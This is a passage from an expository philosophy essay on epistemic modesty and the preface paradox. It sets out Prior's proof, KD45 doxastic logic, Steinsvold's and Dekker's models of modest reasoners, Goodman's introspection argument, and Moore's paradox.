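The proof doesn't depend on Ruth's evidence, and would work equally well for someone who believed M on a whim. In symbols, its conclusion is *B* ∃*p* (*Bp* ∧ ¬*p*) → ∃*p* (*Bp* ∧ ¬*p*). Steinsvold gives a version of the proof and notes that MacIntosh, in 1980, credited it to a 1971 work by the logician Arthur Prior. The idea dates back to at least 1961, when Prior credited P. T. Geach with a version about speech in a paper reprinted in Bartlett's *Reflexivity* (1992). If a Cretan says that not everything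 Cretans say is true, the remark must be true, because if it were false, everything Cretans say would be true, including that remark.

If M is true, one of Ruth's beliefs is false. That belief can't be M, so it must be about Tirana, the farm or something else. Therefore, if the proof is sound, her believing M also makes it certain that one of her *other* beliefs is false.

Steinsvold proves a companion result about ignorance. Suppose Ruth believes that there is some truth she doesn't believe. If this were false, she would believe every truth, including that there is *no* truth she doesn't believe, and her beliefs would contain an explicit contradiction. So if they contain no explicit contradictions, she must be right. This conclusion is much less surprising, since the number of leaves on the nearest tree is either odd or even and Ruth has no belief about which. The argument doesn't require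 her beliefs to be jointly consistent, so she can hold this belief together with M and be right about both.

### The comparison with the liar

M becomes paradoxical if all the other beliefs are true. The earlier reasoner believes only M, that it is Tuesday, and that the shop is open. If it is right about the day and the shop, only M could be false, so M is true exactly when it is false. According to Williams, Olin noticed this problem and avoided it by leaving the modest statement out of the set, remarking that there was "paradox enough" without it.

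The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is also true exactly when it is false, whatever else is the case. M has this property only when someone believes M and has no other false beliefs. If Ruth is wrong about the farm, M is true, and if she didn't believe M and all her beliefs were true, M would be false. Neither case leads to a contradiction. Self-reference is also often harmless. Williams's example is "I have at least one well-evidenced belief", which applies to itself when a person believes it but causes no difficulty.

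A critic may still object that if all the other beliefs are true, M expresses no proposition, meaning nothing that could be true or false. If people can believe only propositions, nobody could then believe M, or even wonder whether it was true. Williams replies that "at least one of my beliefs, including this one, is false" seems to be a perfectly clear thought. He thinks that because the contradiction arises from supposing that all the other beliefs are true, we should reject that supposition rather than deny that M expresses a proposition, and conclude that anyone who believes M has another false belief. He gives the same reply to a critic who thinks M is a proposition that is neither true nor false.

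This is a good reply in Ruth's case. Nobody has shown that all her other beliefs are true, and her record is strong evidence that they aren't all true. The reply is much less convincing for the reasoner with three beliefs. We can check its other beliefs by looking at a calendar and walking to the shop, and a new thought of the reasoner's will not make the shop close. So either the reasoner doesn't really believe M, or it believes something that is neither true nor false.

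### Whether logic can prevent a thought

Prior's work supports the view that the reasoner doesn't believe M. His 1961 theorem applies to saying, fearing, believing and similar attitudes. One instance is about Epimenides, the Cretan who supposedly said that nothing a Cretan says is true. If the remark were true, a Cretan would have said something true, so it seems to be false. But then some Cretan statement is true, and as Alonzo Church pointed out, it must be a different one. Epimenides therefore can't say this unless a Cretan also says something else. If no Cretan does, he hasn't said it, even if he utters the words. By the same reasoning, nobody can believe M without having some other belief that is false.

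Prior stressed that this impossibility is conditional. People who make mistakes, presumably everyone, can believe M. The result is still strange. Suppose the shop is shut, so our reasoner is wrong about it and can hold all three beliefs. If Prior is right, the reasoner can no longer believe M once the owner opens the shop, even if the reasoner is miles away and nothing else in its mind has changed.

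In the reasoner's case, M is clearly the belief that must be given up. Prior found a harder case in a puzzle from the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. Four people each make one statement. A says that 1 and 1 are 2, B says that 2 and 2 are 4, and C says that 2 and 2 are 5. D says that exactly as many truths as falsehoods are spoken on this occasion. If D is right, there are three truths and one falsehood, so D is wrong. If D is wrong, there are two of each, so D is right. It follows logically that the four people can't all have said these things, but there is no more logical reason to think that D failed to say anything than that A did. Prior admitted that he would have liked "a little more favouritism" among the speakers.

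Mackie, in *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?*, finds it very hard to believe that thinking could be "oddly blocked" in this way, as Prior put it. He appeals to Hume's principle that there are no logically necessary connections between distinct events, so one person's remark shouldn't logically require someone else to make another. In his view, if the supposedly impossible event occurred, Epimenides would make his remark with its usual meaning, but in those circumstances nothing would count as its being true or as its not being true. Prior's proof rules this out only because it assumes that every such remark is either true or not true. In Buridan's puzzle, only D's remark has this defect, and the statements about arithmetic are unaffected.

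Mackie also analyses statements that refer partly to themselves by writing out what they say. We can do this for M. Let *Q* be the claim that one of Ruth's other beliefs is false. M amounts to "*Q*, or M is false", and if we keep replacing M with what it says, we get

*Q* ∨ ¬(*Q* ∨ ¬(*Q* ∨ …)).

If *Q* is true, M is true, and we can ignore everything after the first *Q*. If *Q* is false, only "it is false that it is false that …" remains, which never reaches a claim about anything.

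Prior objected that an account like Mackie's leaves onlookers contradicting themselves when they describe the case. Mackie thinks they can avoid this by saying the remark is indeterminate. The standard treatment of the liar divides language into levels so that no sentence can describe its own truth. This is harder to apply here because Ruth can express M without mentioning sentences or truth, by thinking that she believes something to be so and it isn't. *Paradoxes of Intensionality* (2011) treats puzzles that arise from attitudes such as belief as a separate class from those about sets and those about meaning and truth, and argues that this class may require us to rethink the usual remedies. One could also block the proof at line 4 by denying that what holds of every claim Ruth believes must hold of M, but then it would be unclear what "every claim" meant.

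Mackie's account seems the more plausible of the two, because opening a shop shouldn't make someone far away lose a belief. But the account weakens Williams's slogan that once you think you're wrong, you must be right. If you believe M, you can't be wrong about it, but you are right only if you have another false belief.

### Whether the number of beliefs removes the conflict

The contestant reached a contradiction by combining 195 answers with her final remark. To reach a similar one, Ruth would have to combine her modest belief with all but one of her other beliefs, leaving out, say, the one about Tirana. She would then have to recognise that these beliefs together imply that Tirana is not the capital of Albania. Olin's argument needs this last step because its closure principle covers only consequences that a person recognises.

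Williams argues that Ruth can't come to believe the conjunction of all her beliefs. She can't survey her beliefs, since many are unconscious and any list of them would give her new ones to add. Even if she had a complete list, its conjunction would be far too long for her to think, and by Searle's principle she can't believe what she can't think. So even if the principles for combining beliefs are correct, she never acquires two rational beliefs that explicitly contradict each other.

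Williams also offers a defence specific to M. The conjunction of Ruth's other beliefs is not simply the negation of M. Given that she believes M, the conjunction implies that M is both true and false, and Williams denies that evidence for something impossible can count against M. But the proof that M is self-verifying also shows that one of Ruth's other beliefs is false, which contradicts the conjunction. This defence therefore adds little, and the argument depends entirely on the survey problem.

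The survey problem excuses Ruth from combining all her beliefs into one, because rationality can't require her to form a belief that no human being could form. However, the principles for combining beliefs may also be about what her evidence supports, which doesn't depend on how much she can remember. If so, her evidence supports both the claim that all her other beliefs are true and the claim that at least one of them is false, and she avoids the contradiction only because she can't form the first belief.

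The contestant's case makes this worry more pressing. She has the same kind of evidence as Ruth, but few enough beliefs to list on one sheet of paper. If the combining principles are correct, she can derive the contradiction, so she must be irrational somewhere while Ruth is not. It would be odd if people could make their modesty rational by having too many beliefs to keep track of. If the principles are wrong, both women can be rational, and Ruth doesn't need that excuse.

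Ruth can defend herself better by appealing to small doubts about each belief. If she has 10,000 independent beliefs and a credence of 0.999 in each, she should expect about ten to be false, and the chance that all are true is about 1 in 22,000. This gives her no reason to believe the conjunction of her beliefs, whether or not she could think it. Williams's point still explains why no human will ever reason her way from total modesty to an explicit contradiction. It doesn't help, and wasn't meant to help, an ideal thinker who could survey all its beliefs.

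### Self-verification as a reason to believe

So far Ruth's reason for believing M has been her record of mistakes. The proof seems to offer another reason, which is that if you believe M, you are certain to gain a true belief. This reason would be available even to someone who had never made a mistake.

In *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, Willard-Kyle examines the principle behind this idea. According to the doctrine, knowing that you would necessarily be right if you now believed *p* is enough to make it rationally permissible for you to believe *p*. Descartes seems to rely on it when he argues that "I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. It also suits anyone who holds that accuracy is the only basic value in belief, because it lets a person gain a truth without risking an error. In one example from the paper, a friendly demon makes a coin land whichever way you believe it will.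 You have no evidence favouring heads or tails, but it seems permissible to believe either.

Willard-Kyle nevertheless rejects the doctrine, using beliefs about the quality of other beliefs. Suppose that believing something is always irrational if you think it is irrational for you to believe it. Ruth rationally believes that Tirana is the capital of Albania. If she now decided that it was irrational for her to believe this, her decision would make it irrational, so she would be right. She would gain a true belief, but only by making a rational belief irrational for no reason.

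Many philosophers doubt that a belief becomes irrational so easily, so Willard-Kyle also gives a weaker version. He calls a belief "besmirched" if there is anything at all wrong with it. If Ruth thinks her belief about Tirana is besmirched but keeps it, her beliefs are at least slightly in tension, which is enough to make her right. It would still be foolish of her to think this just to be right. One can resist this argument only by saying that what people think of their own beliefs has no effect on how good those beliefs are, which Willard-Kyle considers too extreme.

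He also looks for ways to repair the doctrine. One would exclude beliefs that help to make themselves true, but this would rule out "I am thinking", which Descartes was surely entitled to believe. Another would require that the opposite belief necessarily be false. This keeps "I exist" and excludes Ruth's needless criticism of her belief about Tirana, but it also excludes both beliefs about the demon's coin. It would exclude M as well, since the opposite of M is "all my beliefs are true", and someone who believed that would not necessarily be wrong.

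M also differs from the belief about the coin because no demon arranges the world to fit it. If M is true, that is because some other belief is false, such as Ruth's belief about the farm. Suppose our reasoner has just checked the calendar and the shop, and decides to believe M to gain a guaranteed truth. It could then argue that M is true because it believes M, so either it isn't Tuesday or the shop is shut. But nobody could discover that a shop was shut in this way. On Prior's view, the reasoner has failed to believe M, while on Mackie's it has a belief that is neither true nor false. Willard-Kyle defines an infallible claim as one that a person cannot *falsely* believe, and notes that this is equivalent to guaranteed truth only if every belief is either true or false. If Mackie is right, M is infallible in this sense, but its truth is not guaranteed.

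So Ruth needs some reason to think that one of her other beliefs is false before she can rely on the proof, and the proof can't supply that reason. Willard-Kyle allows that humility may often require people to think that something is wrong with their beliefs. He objects only when their sole reason for thinking so is that it would make them right. Ruth has better grounds for M, such as having mistaken the divorced colleague for a widower and the hay fever tablets for painkillers.

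## Modesty in the formal logic of belief

Ruth has too many beliefs to survey, and her logic is imperfect. An ideal thinker would have neither limitation, but some of its information could still be wrong, so it could have the same evidence for total modesty as Ruth has. It is harder to say whether it could also believe that some of its beliefs are false. Philosophers usually approach this question through doxastic logic, which studies how a reasoner's beliefs relate to one another and to its beliefs about itself.

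### The KD45 axioms

The most widely used system is KD45, named after its four axioms, K, D, 4 and 5. *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification* describes it as the usual baseline for belief.

| Label | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | *B*(*p* → *q*) → (*Bp* → *Bq*) | A reasoner that believes *p* and believes "if *p* then *q*" also believes *q* |
| D | *Bp* → ¬*B*¬*p* | It never believes both a claim and its negation |
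| 4 | *Bp* → *BBp* | If it believes *p*, it believes that it believes *p* |
| 5 | ¬*Bp* → *B*¬*Bp* | If it doesn't believe *p*, it believes that it doesn't |

The reasoner also believes every theorem of the system. Together with K, this makes its beliefs closed under logic, so they obey the conjunction principle. The pub quiz contestant therefore can't be a KD45 reasoner. She would have to combine her 196 answers into one belief, which would contradict her final remark, and D rules out contradictory beliefs. Total modesty is harder to exclude because it doesn't list the beliefs it is about.

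Axioms 4 and 5 are called positive and negative introspection. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* explains the reasoning behind them in the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's system. Knowledge requires truth, to which a person has no direct access, whereas belief is a state of her own mind. She can therefore be wrong about the farm but not about what she believes. Stalnaker's system has D as an axiom, and the rest of KD45 follows from his principles connecting belief with knowledge. One of these is that anyone who believes something also believes that she *knows* it. As the paper points out, this is closer to conviction than to ordinary belief. Ruth could believe that her cousin sold the farm in 1998 without believing that she knows it.

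### A model with two worlds

Logicians usually study KD45 with models made of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. For each world, the model specifies which worlds the reasoner considers possible there. The reasoner believes *p* in a world if *p* is true in every world it considers possible there. It can have false beliefs because the worlds it considers possible may not include the one it is in.

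Suppose there are only two worlds, *a* and *b*, and an idealised Ruth with perfect logic. Her cousin sold the farm in *b* but not in *a*, the actual world. In both worlds, she considers only *b* possible. Her beliefs satisfy D because she always considers some world possible, and they satisfy 4 and 5 because she has the same beliefs in both worlds. The model contains only four claims, one for each set of worlds.

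| Claim | Where it is true | Does Ruth believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cousin sold the farm | Only in *b* | Yes |
| The cousin did not sell the farm | Only in *a* | No |
| He either sold it or didn't | In both worlds | Yes |
| He both sold it and didn't | In neither world | No |

Ruth is wrong about the farm, so the statement "at least one of my beliefs is false" is true in *a*. In *b*, both of her beliefs are true and the statement is false. Since *b* is the only world she considers possible, she believes she has no false beliefs. The modesty statement is true in the same world as "the cousin did not sell the farm", so in this model they are the same claim, and Ruth could believe that one of her beliefs is false only by changing her mind about the farm.

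This model is so small that Ruth has nothing else to be wrong about, but adding more worlds doesn't help, even if she is unsure about thousands of other things.

### Why KD45 excludes modesty

Suppose a KD45 reasoner is in some world *w*.

1. By D, it considers at least one world possible. Call this world *z*.
2. By 4 and 5, it is right about what it does and doesn't believe, so it considers the same worlds possible in *z* as in *w*. In particular, it considers *z* possible in *z*.
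3. Whatever it believes in *z* is therefore true in *z*.
4. So "at least one of my beliefs is false" is false in *z*.
5. Since the reasoner considers *z* possible in *w*, it doesn't believe the modesty statement in *w*.

The third step uses a general fact that Fan (2024), in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, states for a logic of being wrong: if a reasoner in some world considers that same world possible, it has no false beliefs there. Steinsvold uses essentially the same argument to show that KD45 is incompatible with the axiom of epistemic modesty, *B* ∃*p* (*Bp* ∧ ¬*p*), if *p* ranges over all sets of worlds. Because the argument applies to every world that the reasoner considers possible, it also shows that the reasoner believes all its beliefs are true. Ding (2021), in *Propositional Quantification and Comparison in Modal Logic*, calls this principle "Immod" and argues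 that a logic of belief should not include it, although it holds in every ordinary possible-worlds model of KD45.

The result is surprising because KD45 seems to make a much weaker demand. For each claim *p*, it requires the reasoner to believe "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true". We can check this by considering two cases. If the reasoner believes *p*, it also believes this conditional, which follows from *p*. If it doesn't believe *p*, then by axiom 5 it believes that it doesn't, and the conditional follows from that instead. We can call this item-by-item commitment, because it treats each claim separately. Wholesale commitment is the belief that *all* one's beliefs are true. In symbols, they are

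∀*p* *B*(*Bp* → *p*) and *B* ∀*p* (*Bp* → *p*),

where ∀*p* means "for every claim *p*". Steinsvold finds the first reasonable, since the point of having enough evidence for a belief is to be able to regard it as correct. He considers the second immodest.

The step from believing each conditional to believing that all of them are true is an instance of the Barcan formula. Ordinary possible-worlds models guarantee this step, because if each conditional is true in every world the reasoner considers possible, then all of them are true in each of those worlds. The step resembles the conjunction principle, except that it can combine infinitely many beliefs. An author who doubts that she may combine 299 beliefs has even more reason to doubt this step.

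Probability gives another reason to doubt that KD45 describes ordinary belief. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) shows that if a reasoner has one fixed set of credences and believes only what has a credence of 1, its beliefs obey exactly the KD45 axioms. The worlds in which it has a false belief have a total probability of 0. Such a reasoner can have false beliefs, but is certain that it has none. Ruth's credence in each of her beliefs was only 0.999, so she never had this certainty. The result suggests that KD45 is a better logic of certainty than of ordinary belief.

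KD45 does allow modesty about ignorance. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that a KD45 reasoner can't believe "*p* is true and I don't believe *p*", but it can believe that either *p* or *q* is a truth it doesn't believe. Suppose it has seen someone hide a coin under one of two cups but doesn't know which. It believes neither that the coin is under the left cup nor that it is under the right one, and it knows that it has neither belief. It can therefore conclude that one of these two claims is a truth it doesn't believe.

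A KD45 reasoner can think that it has missed a truth without knowing which one, but it can't think in the same way that it has accepted a falsehood. Suppose it tried to believe that either *p* or *q* was a false belief of its own. If it believed both *p* and *q*, it would also have to believe that they were not both true. If it believed only one, it would know which one and would also have to believe it was false. If it believed neither, it would know that neither was a false belief.

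### Quantifying over variant models

Steinsvold proposes two ways to reconcile KD45 with modesty. The first keeps the usual account of belief but changes the meaning of "some claim". It uses bisimulation quantifiers, which he takes from the logician Tim French. On the ordinary reading, "there is some claim *p* such that …" is about the sets of worlds in a given model. On the new reading, the statement is true if there is a suitable *p* in a variant of the model. The variant must match the original in every respect we can describe without mentioning *p*, but it may contain duplicates of a world, and *p* may be true in one duplicate and false in another.

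In world *b*, the cousin sold the farm and all of Ruth's beliefs were true. We can vary the example by adding a duplicate of this world, *b*\*, in which the cousin also sold the farm. In both worlds, Ruth considers only *b* possible. We then introduce a claim *q* that is true in *b* and false in *b*\*.

In *b*\*, Ruth believes *q* because *q* is true in *b*, the only world she considers possible. But *q* is false in *b*\*, so she has a false belief there. The two worlds differ only in whether *q* is true. The farm has the same history in both, and Ruth has the same beliefs about it and about herself. On the new reading, this is enough to make "some claim is a false belief of mine" true in *b* as well, so Ruth believes it.

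The same construction works for every world in every KD45 model. The reasoner still has item-by-item commitment, because the proof by two cases is still valid for each claim. But the Barcan formula fails, because the reasoner no longer has wholesale commitment and in fact believes that some of its beliefs are false.

Steinsvold shows that French's quantifiers have a wider consequence. If a statement is only about "some" or "all" claims, mentions none in particular, and is true in one world of one model, then it is true in every world of every model, and the reasoner believes it. So every KD45 reasoner has a false belief and believes that it does. It also believes that there is some claim on which it has no opinion.

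Steinsvold defends this with an account of modesty on which a modest person has an accurate view of her own qualities, good or bad. He points out that John von Neumann could have called himself exceptional at calculating without being immodest, because it was true. Similarly, the reasoner is right that its introspection is perfect and that it has at least one false belief.

However, this modesty has little to do with Ruth's reasons for being modest. She is modest because she knows she has often been wrong, whereas this reasoner would be modest even with a perfect record. Steinsvold says that we can restrict the axiom to situations in which modesty is justified. But if the models leave out all other situations, we can't use them to explain how evidence of past mistakes makes a difference. The new claim *q* is also a strange thing to be wrong about. It marks a difference between two otherwise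 identical worlds, while Ruth expects to be wrong about things like farms and hay fever tablets.

### An infinite lottery

The second proposal keeps the ordinary meaning of "some claim" and changes what counts as believing. It uses topology, a branch of mathematics that marks certain sets of points as "open". Here the points are worlds, and we can think of an open set as a piece of evidence. The reasoner believes *p* in a world *w* if *p* is true everywhere in some open set containing *w*, except possibly in *w* itself. This exception allows beliefs to be false.

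Steinsvold uses a model with infinitely many worlds, in which the open sets are the empty set and every set that leaves out only finitely many worlds. The definition of belief then simplifies so that the reasoner believes a claim exactly when it is true in all but finitely many worlds.

We can picture this as a lottery with a ticket for every whole number and exactly one winner. In world 7, ticket 7 wins. The claim "ticket 7 will lose" is false only in that world, so the reasoner believes it. For the same reason, the reasoner believes of each other ticket that it will lose. The reasoner also believes that some ticket will win, since that is true in every world.

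These beliefs satisfy the KD45 axioms. If each of two claims is false in only finitely many worlds, so is their conjunction, and a similar argument establishes K. There are infinitely many worlds, so a claim and its negation can't each be false in only finitely many of them, and D holds. The reasoner has the same beliefs whichever ticket wins, so its introspection is perfect, as axioms 4 and 5 require.

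Whichever ticket wins, the reasoner's belief that this ticket will lose is false. "All my beliefs are true" is therefore false in every world, so the reasoner believes its negation, "at least one of my beliefs is false". The reasoner is still committed to its beliefs item by item. For example, it believes "if I believe that ticket 7 will lose, then it will lose", which is false only in world 7.

This works because the reasoner can combine any finite number of its beliefs but not all of them. It can believe that none of the first million tickets will win, because that is false in only a million worlds, but it can't believe that no ticket will win. Its beliefs are consistent in the sense that D requires, and any finite number of them can be true together. But they can't all be true together, so they are inconsistent in the same sense as the contestant's, except that the inconsistent list is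 infinite in Steinsvold's model and finite in the contestant's case.

The model is also hard to interpret. A complete description of a world is true in only one world, so the reasoner believes that every such description is false, including the correct one. Steinsvold considers two explanations. The first draws on the philosopher Patrick Grim's argument that the idea of a totality of truths is incoherent. If Grim is right, a complete description of a world makes no sense. The second is that any complete description is so improbable that the reasoner is justified in rejecting it. Steinsvold says this second explanation raises difficult questions. One of them also arises for ordinary lotteries, where many philosophers deny that we should believe a ticket will lose just because of the odds.

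Alexandru Baltag and three colleagues objected that, on this topological account, a reasoner has a false belief in every world of every model, because it always denies the complete description of its actual situation. In reply, Steinsvold cited Prior's proof that anyone who believes the modesty statement has a false belief. He argued that if always having a false belief is a problem, the problem lies in the axiom of modesty, which seems plausible.

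This reply answers the complaint that the reasoner must have *some* false belief, but not the complaint about which belief it is. Prior's proof doesn't identify the error, so it gives no reason to expect a modest reasoner to be wrong about the complete description of its world. Steinsvold has a better response to the rival account that Baltag and colleagues favour. That account builds on Stalnaker's idea that a person believes something when she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Steinsvold proves that the two accounts agree wherever his own satisfies KD45, so the reasoner in the infinite lottery has the same false belief on the rival account. But the rival account allows other models in which the reasoner makes no mistakes.

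### What the two proposals have in common

Steinsvold conjectured that exactly the same statements are valid on both proposals, although the two look very different. Dekker (2023), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, proved the conjecture by finding a single set of axioms that is complete for both. Dekker also showed that every statement containing "some claim" or "every claim" is equivalent to one without these phrases, so a computer can check whether any statement is a theorem.

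One of Dekker's axioms is a generalised form of modesty. For any claim φ, it says that there is a *false* claim that the reasoner believes to be equivalent to φ:

∃*p* (¬*p* ∧ *B*(*p* ↔ φ)).

We can derive modesty from this by letting φ be a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it isn't". By the axiom, there is then a false claim *p* that the reasoner believes to be equivalent to φ. The reasoner believes every logical truth, so it believes φ and therefore *p*, which means it has a false belief. This conclusion is a theorem, and the reasoner believes all theorems, so it believes that it has a false belief.

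For a reasoner with perfect logic, one mistake is enough to satisfy the axiom, even though the axiom sounds much stronger because it supplies a false counterpart for every claim. Suppose the idealised Ruth wrongly believes that her cousin sold the farm. She will then believe that "Tirana is the capital of Albania" is equivalent to "Tirana is the capital of Albania and my cousin sold the farm". The second claim is false because her cousin didn't sell the farm. Fan proves a closely related result: if a reasoner is wrong about one claim, it believes any other claim exactly when it is wrong about the conjunction of the two.

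Another, more demanding axiom of Dekker's says that whenever the reasoner leaves a possibility open, some further claim divides it into two parts, both of which the reasoner leaves open. In both proposals, every possibility the reasoner considers can therefore be made more specific. Bisimulation quantifiers divide possibilities by adding duplicate worlds, while the infinite lottery starts with enough worlds to divide any open possibility again and again. In the two-world model, by contrast, the possibility that Ruth was in *b* could not be divided any further, and she could not consider that she might have made a mistake there.

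### Knowing what one does not believe

Jeremy Goodman instead questions one of the axioms. In the abstract for *I'm mistaken*, a talk at the Australian National University, Goodman (2022) reports a proof that if a modest person knows exactly which beliefs she has and lacks, her beliefs must be inconsistent. We can prove this without a model or any assumption about how people combine their beliefs.

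1. Suppose that a person's beliefs are consistent, so there is a possible situation in which everything she actually believes is true.
2. She believes that at least one of her beliefs is false. This must be true in that situation, so she has a false belief there.
3. Her actual beliefs are all true in that situation, so the false belief must be a new one, in some claim *q* that she doesn't actually believe.
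4. But she knows what she doesn't believe, so she actually believes that she doesn't believe *q*. This must also be true in that situation.
5. So in that situation she both believes *q* and doesn't believe it, which is impossible.

The infinite lottery is no exception to this theorem. Its reasoner is modest and perfectly introspective, and its beliefs can't all be true.

The fourth step of the proof depends on axiom 5, the introspection principle that the person knows what she doesn't believe. The proof doesn't use axiom 4, the principle that she knows what she does believe. Goodman argues that ordinary people don't have perfect introspection, and that even a very demanding ideal of rationality shouldn't require them to know what they don't believe.

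There is a good reason to treat the two halves differently. A person may find out that she believes something just by noticing that belief, but to find out that she *doesn't* believe something, she has to check it against everything she believes. If her beliefs are closed under logic, she also has to know that it doesn't follow from her other beliefs. A mathematician can show that a theorem follows from some axioms by giving a proof, but there is no general method for showing that no proof exists.

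Without axiom 5, Ruth's beliefs can be consistent. Suppose she has no opinion about where her dentist grew up. We can imagine a situation in which everything she actually believes is true but she also believes, wrongly, that the dentist grew up in Cardiff. This extra belief makes "At least one of my beliefs is false" true in that situation, so all her actual beliefs can be true together. By Prior's proof, though, if she believes the modesty statement, one of the beliefs she actually has is false.

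However, this defence depends on what Ruth means by "my beliefs". In the imagined situation, the phrase covers a belief she doesn't actually have, a reading Williams ruled out. If Ruth means only her actual beliefs, the dentist is irrelevant, and her beliefs are inconsistent however little she knows about her own mind. Her record seems to support both readings, since it gives her reason to think that the very beliefs she now holds include a mistake.

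Goodman accepts that ordinary people have inconsistent beliefs in some variants of the preface case, but denies that this has anything to do with their modesty. In the pub quiz, for example, someone could believe every answer on an expert's list of capitals and also believe that the list contains an error. Her beliefs would be inconsistent even though none of them was about her own beliefs. Goodman's theorem leaves open whether such beliefs can be rational, which was the question about the contestant.

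The theorem also leaves open whether a reasoner with perfect logic could be modest and consistent if it always knew what it *did* believe. Goodman says that it could, if we understand perfect introspection properly, and describes a model to show this.

Imagine a gardener with perfect logic who always believes that there are more snails in her garden than there are, and who considers every higher number possible. If there are three snails, she believes that there are more than three. She also correctly believes that she has this belief, because in every situation she considers possible, she would still believe that there were more than three. The same holds for everything else she believes.

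The gardener is modest, because in each of these situations she would have a false belief about the number of snails. If there were ten snails, for example, she would wrongly believe there were more than ten. Her beliefs are also consistent. The beliefs she has when there are three snails would all be true if there were ten, including her belief that she has a false belief.

She doesn't always know when she lacks a belief. With three snails in the garden, she doesn't believe that there are more than four. But she would believe it if there were four, and she considers four possible, so she doesn't know that she lacks this belief. If she did know, she could rule out four or more snails. Since she already believes that there are more than three, no possibilities would be left.

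The example works only because there is no limit to the number of snails. If the garden could hold at most 100, a gardener with 100 snails would have to believe that there were more than 100. The same problem arises in any model with finitely many worlds that satisfies D and 4, provided "some claim" has its ordinary meaning. From any starting world, we can keep moving to a world that the reasoner considers possible in the current one, and eventually we must return to a world we have already visited. By axiom 4, the reasoner considers that world possible both in the starting world and in that world itself. It therefore has no false beliefs there, so it can't have been modest in the starting world.

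Dropping axiom 5 is also not enough if the reasoner keeps the item-by-item commitment *B*(*Bp* → *p*). Steinsvold's proof that KD45 excludes modesty uses only this commitment and D, and he describes a system that has the commitment as an axiom in place of 5. The proof doesn't apply to the gardener because she lacks the commitment for some claims. With three snails in the garden, she thinks there may be exactly four, in which case she would wrongly believe that there were more than four. She therefore doesn't believe "if I believe that there are more than four snails, then there are more than four". She has this confidence in every claim she already believes, but not in everything she might turn out to believe.

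## Commitment to the truth of one's beliefs

For every claim she believes, the gardener also believes that if she believes it, it is true. So does anyone who reasons well, because the conditional follows from the claim itself. Many philosophers think belief involves a deeper commitment to truth than this, and some think a modest person violates that commitment.

### What believing a claim involves

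In *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, Fileva lists several signs that belief is connected to truth. To believe that the street floods in heavy rain is to believe that this is true. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas a desire is not defective just because it goes unsatisfied. People can't believe whatever they please, even for a large reward. Philosophers often sum this up by saying that belief "aims at the truth", a phrase that Bernard Williams introduced in 1973.

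If belief aims at truth, a modest person aims at the truth with every belief and expects some of them to be false. Similarly, an archer can aim each of 100 arrows at the target while believing, from long experience, that a few will miss. Her attitude would be odd only if she were sure that the arrow now on her bow would miss and still claimed to be trying to hit the target with it.

Fileva denies that belief in general has an aim. She imagines being gravely ill and coming to believe that she will recover, partly because she thinks the belief will help. The aim of that belief seems to be recovery. Evidence still limits what she can rationally believe, since she could not rationally believe that she had *already* recovered. But this limit does not make truth one of the belief's aims, just as legal limits on where people walk do not make legality an aim of every walk.

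Either way, the connection with truth applies to one belief at a time. Ruth can ask whether her evidence about Tirana is good enough, and then ask the same about the farm. Neither question is about whether all her beliefs are true.

### From each belief to all of them

*Lottery and Fallibility Paradoxes* (2005), a blog post, presents a short argument. Believing something is believing it to be true, so for each of my beliefs, I believe that it is true. So I believe that all my beliefs are true. But I know that I am fallible and that some of them are false, which is a contradiction.

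The argument starts from item-by-item commitment and ends with wholesale commitment. A short list shows what it leaves out. Suppose a woman believes three things about her town, and is therefore committed to each of these:

- If I believe that the bridge opened in 1871, then it did.
- If I believe that the mill burned down in 1902, then it did.
- If I believe that the mayor in 1910 was a brewer, then he was.

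To conclude that all her beliefs are true, she has to combine the three beliefs into one, which requires the conjunction principle. She also has to believe that she has no other beliefs, just as Makinson's author needs a complete list of her claims. Ruth can't survey her beliefs, so she can't be sure that any list of them is complete.

Logicians sometimes overlook the difference between believing of each of one's beliefs that it is true and believing that all of them are true. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, says that a conceited reasoner, in Smullyan's sense, "believes herself to have no false beliefs". Smullyan's definition requires only that she believe the conditional *Bp* → *p* for each claim *p* separately. Rieger's description is correct for ordinary possible-worlds models of KD45, but only because the Barcan formula holds in them, which allows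 the inference from believing each conditional to believing that they all hold.

Rieger also has a more technical objection to conceit. Following Peter Milne, he thinks that anything a reasoner believes purely as a matter of logic should itself be a truth of that logic. KD45 violates this principle. A KD45 reasoner believes *Bp* → *p* for every *p*, but *Bp* → *p* isn't a theorem of KD45, because KD45 allows false beliefs.

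Denying that we are committed to the conjunction of all our beliefs may not be enough to make modesty coherent. Benbaji (2006), in *A New Puzzle about Believed Fallibility*, starts with an argument that it is incoherent to believe one has a false belief. He points out that the argument assumes we are committed to this conjunction, and proposes a more intuitive notion of commitment on which we are not. But he then uses that notion in a new argument from modesty to a contradiction. The modus ponens version of the preface paradox also reaches a contradiction without the conjunction principle. However, if a person's beliefs are logically independent, a contradiction derived from their contents and the modesty statement must use every one, since any belief left out could be the false one. Someone with thousands of slightly uncertain beliefs therefore has the same reason to distrust the derivation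 as to distrust a very long conjunction.

### Moore's paradox

"It's raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd to say, although it could easily be true. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in the 1940s. Philosophers distinguish an omissive form, "*p*, and I don't believe that *p*", from a commissive form, "*p*, and I believe that *p* is false". "I believe that *p*, but *p* is false" is a version of the commissive form.

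In *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, Páez (2020) lists small changes that remove the absurdity. Ruth's sister can say "She believes that he sold the farm, but he didn't". Ruth can say of herself at fifty "I believed that he was a widower, but he wasn't". She can also say "Suppose that he didn't sell the farm but I believe that he did". But she can't sensibly assert "I believe that he sold the farm, but he didn't".

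Jaakko Hintikka explained this in 1962 by arguing that although the omissive sentence is consistent, nobody can consistently believe it. A similar argument works for the commissive form.

1. Suppose Ruth believes "I believe that he sold the farm, and he didn't sell it".
2. Anyone who believes "*p* and *q*" believes *q*, so she believes that he didn't sell it.
3. If the belief in line 1 is true, she also believes that he did sell it.
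4. She would then have explicitly contradictory beliefs.

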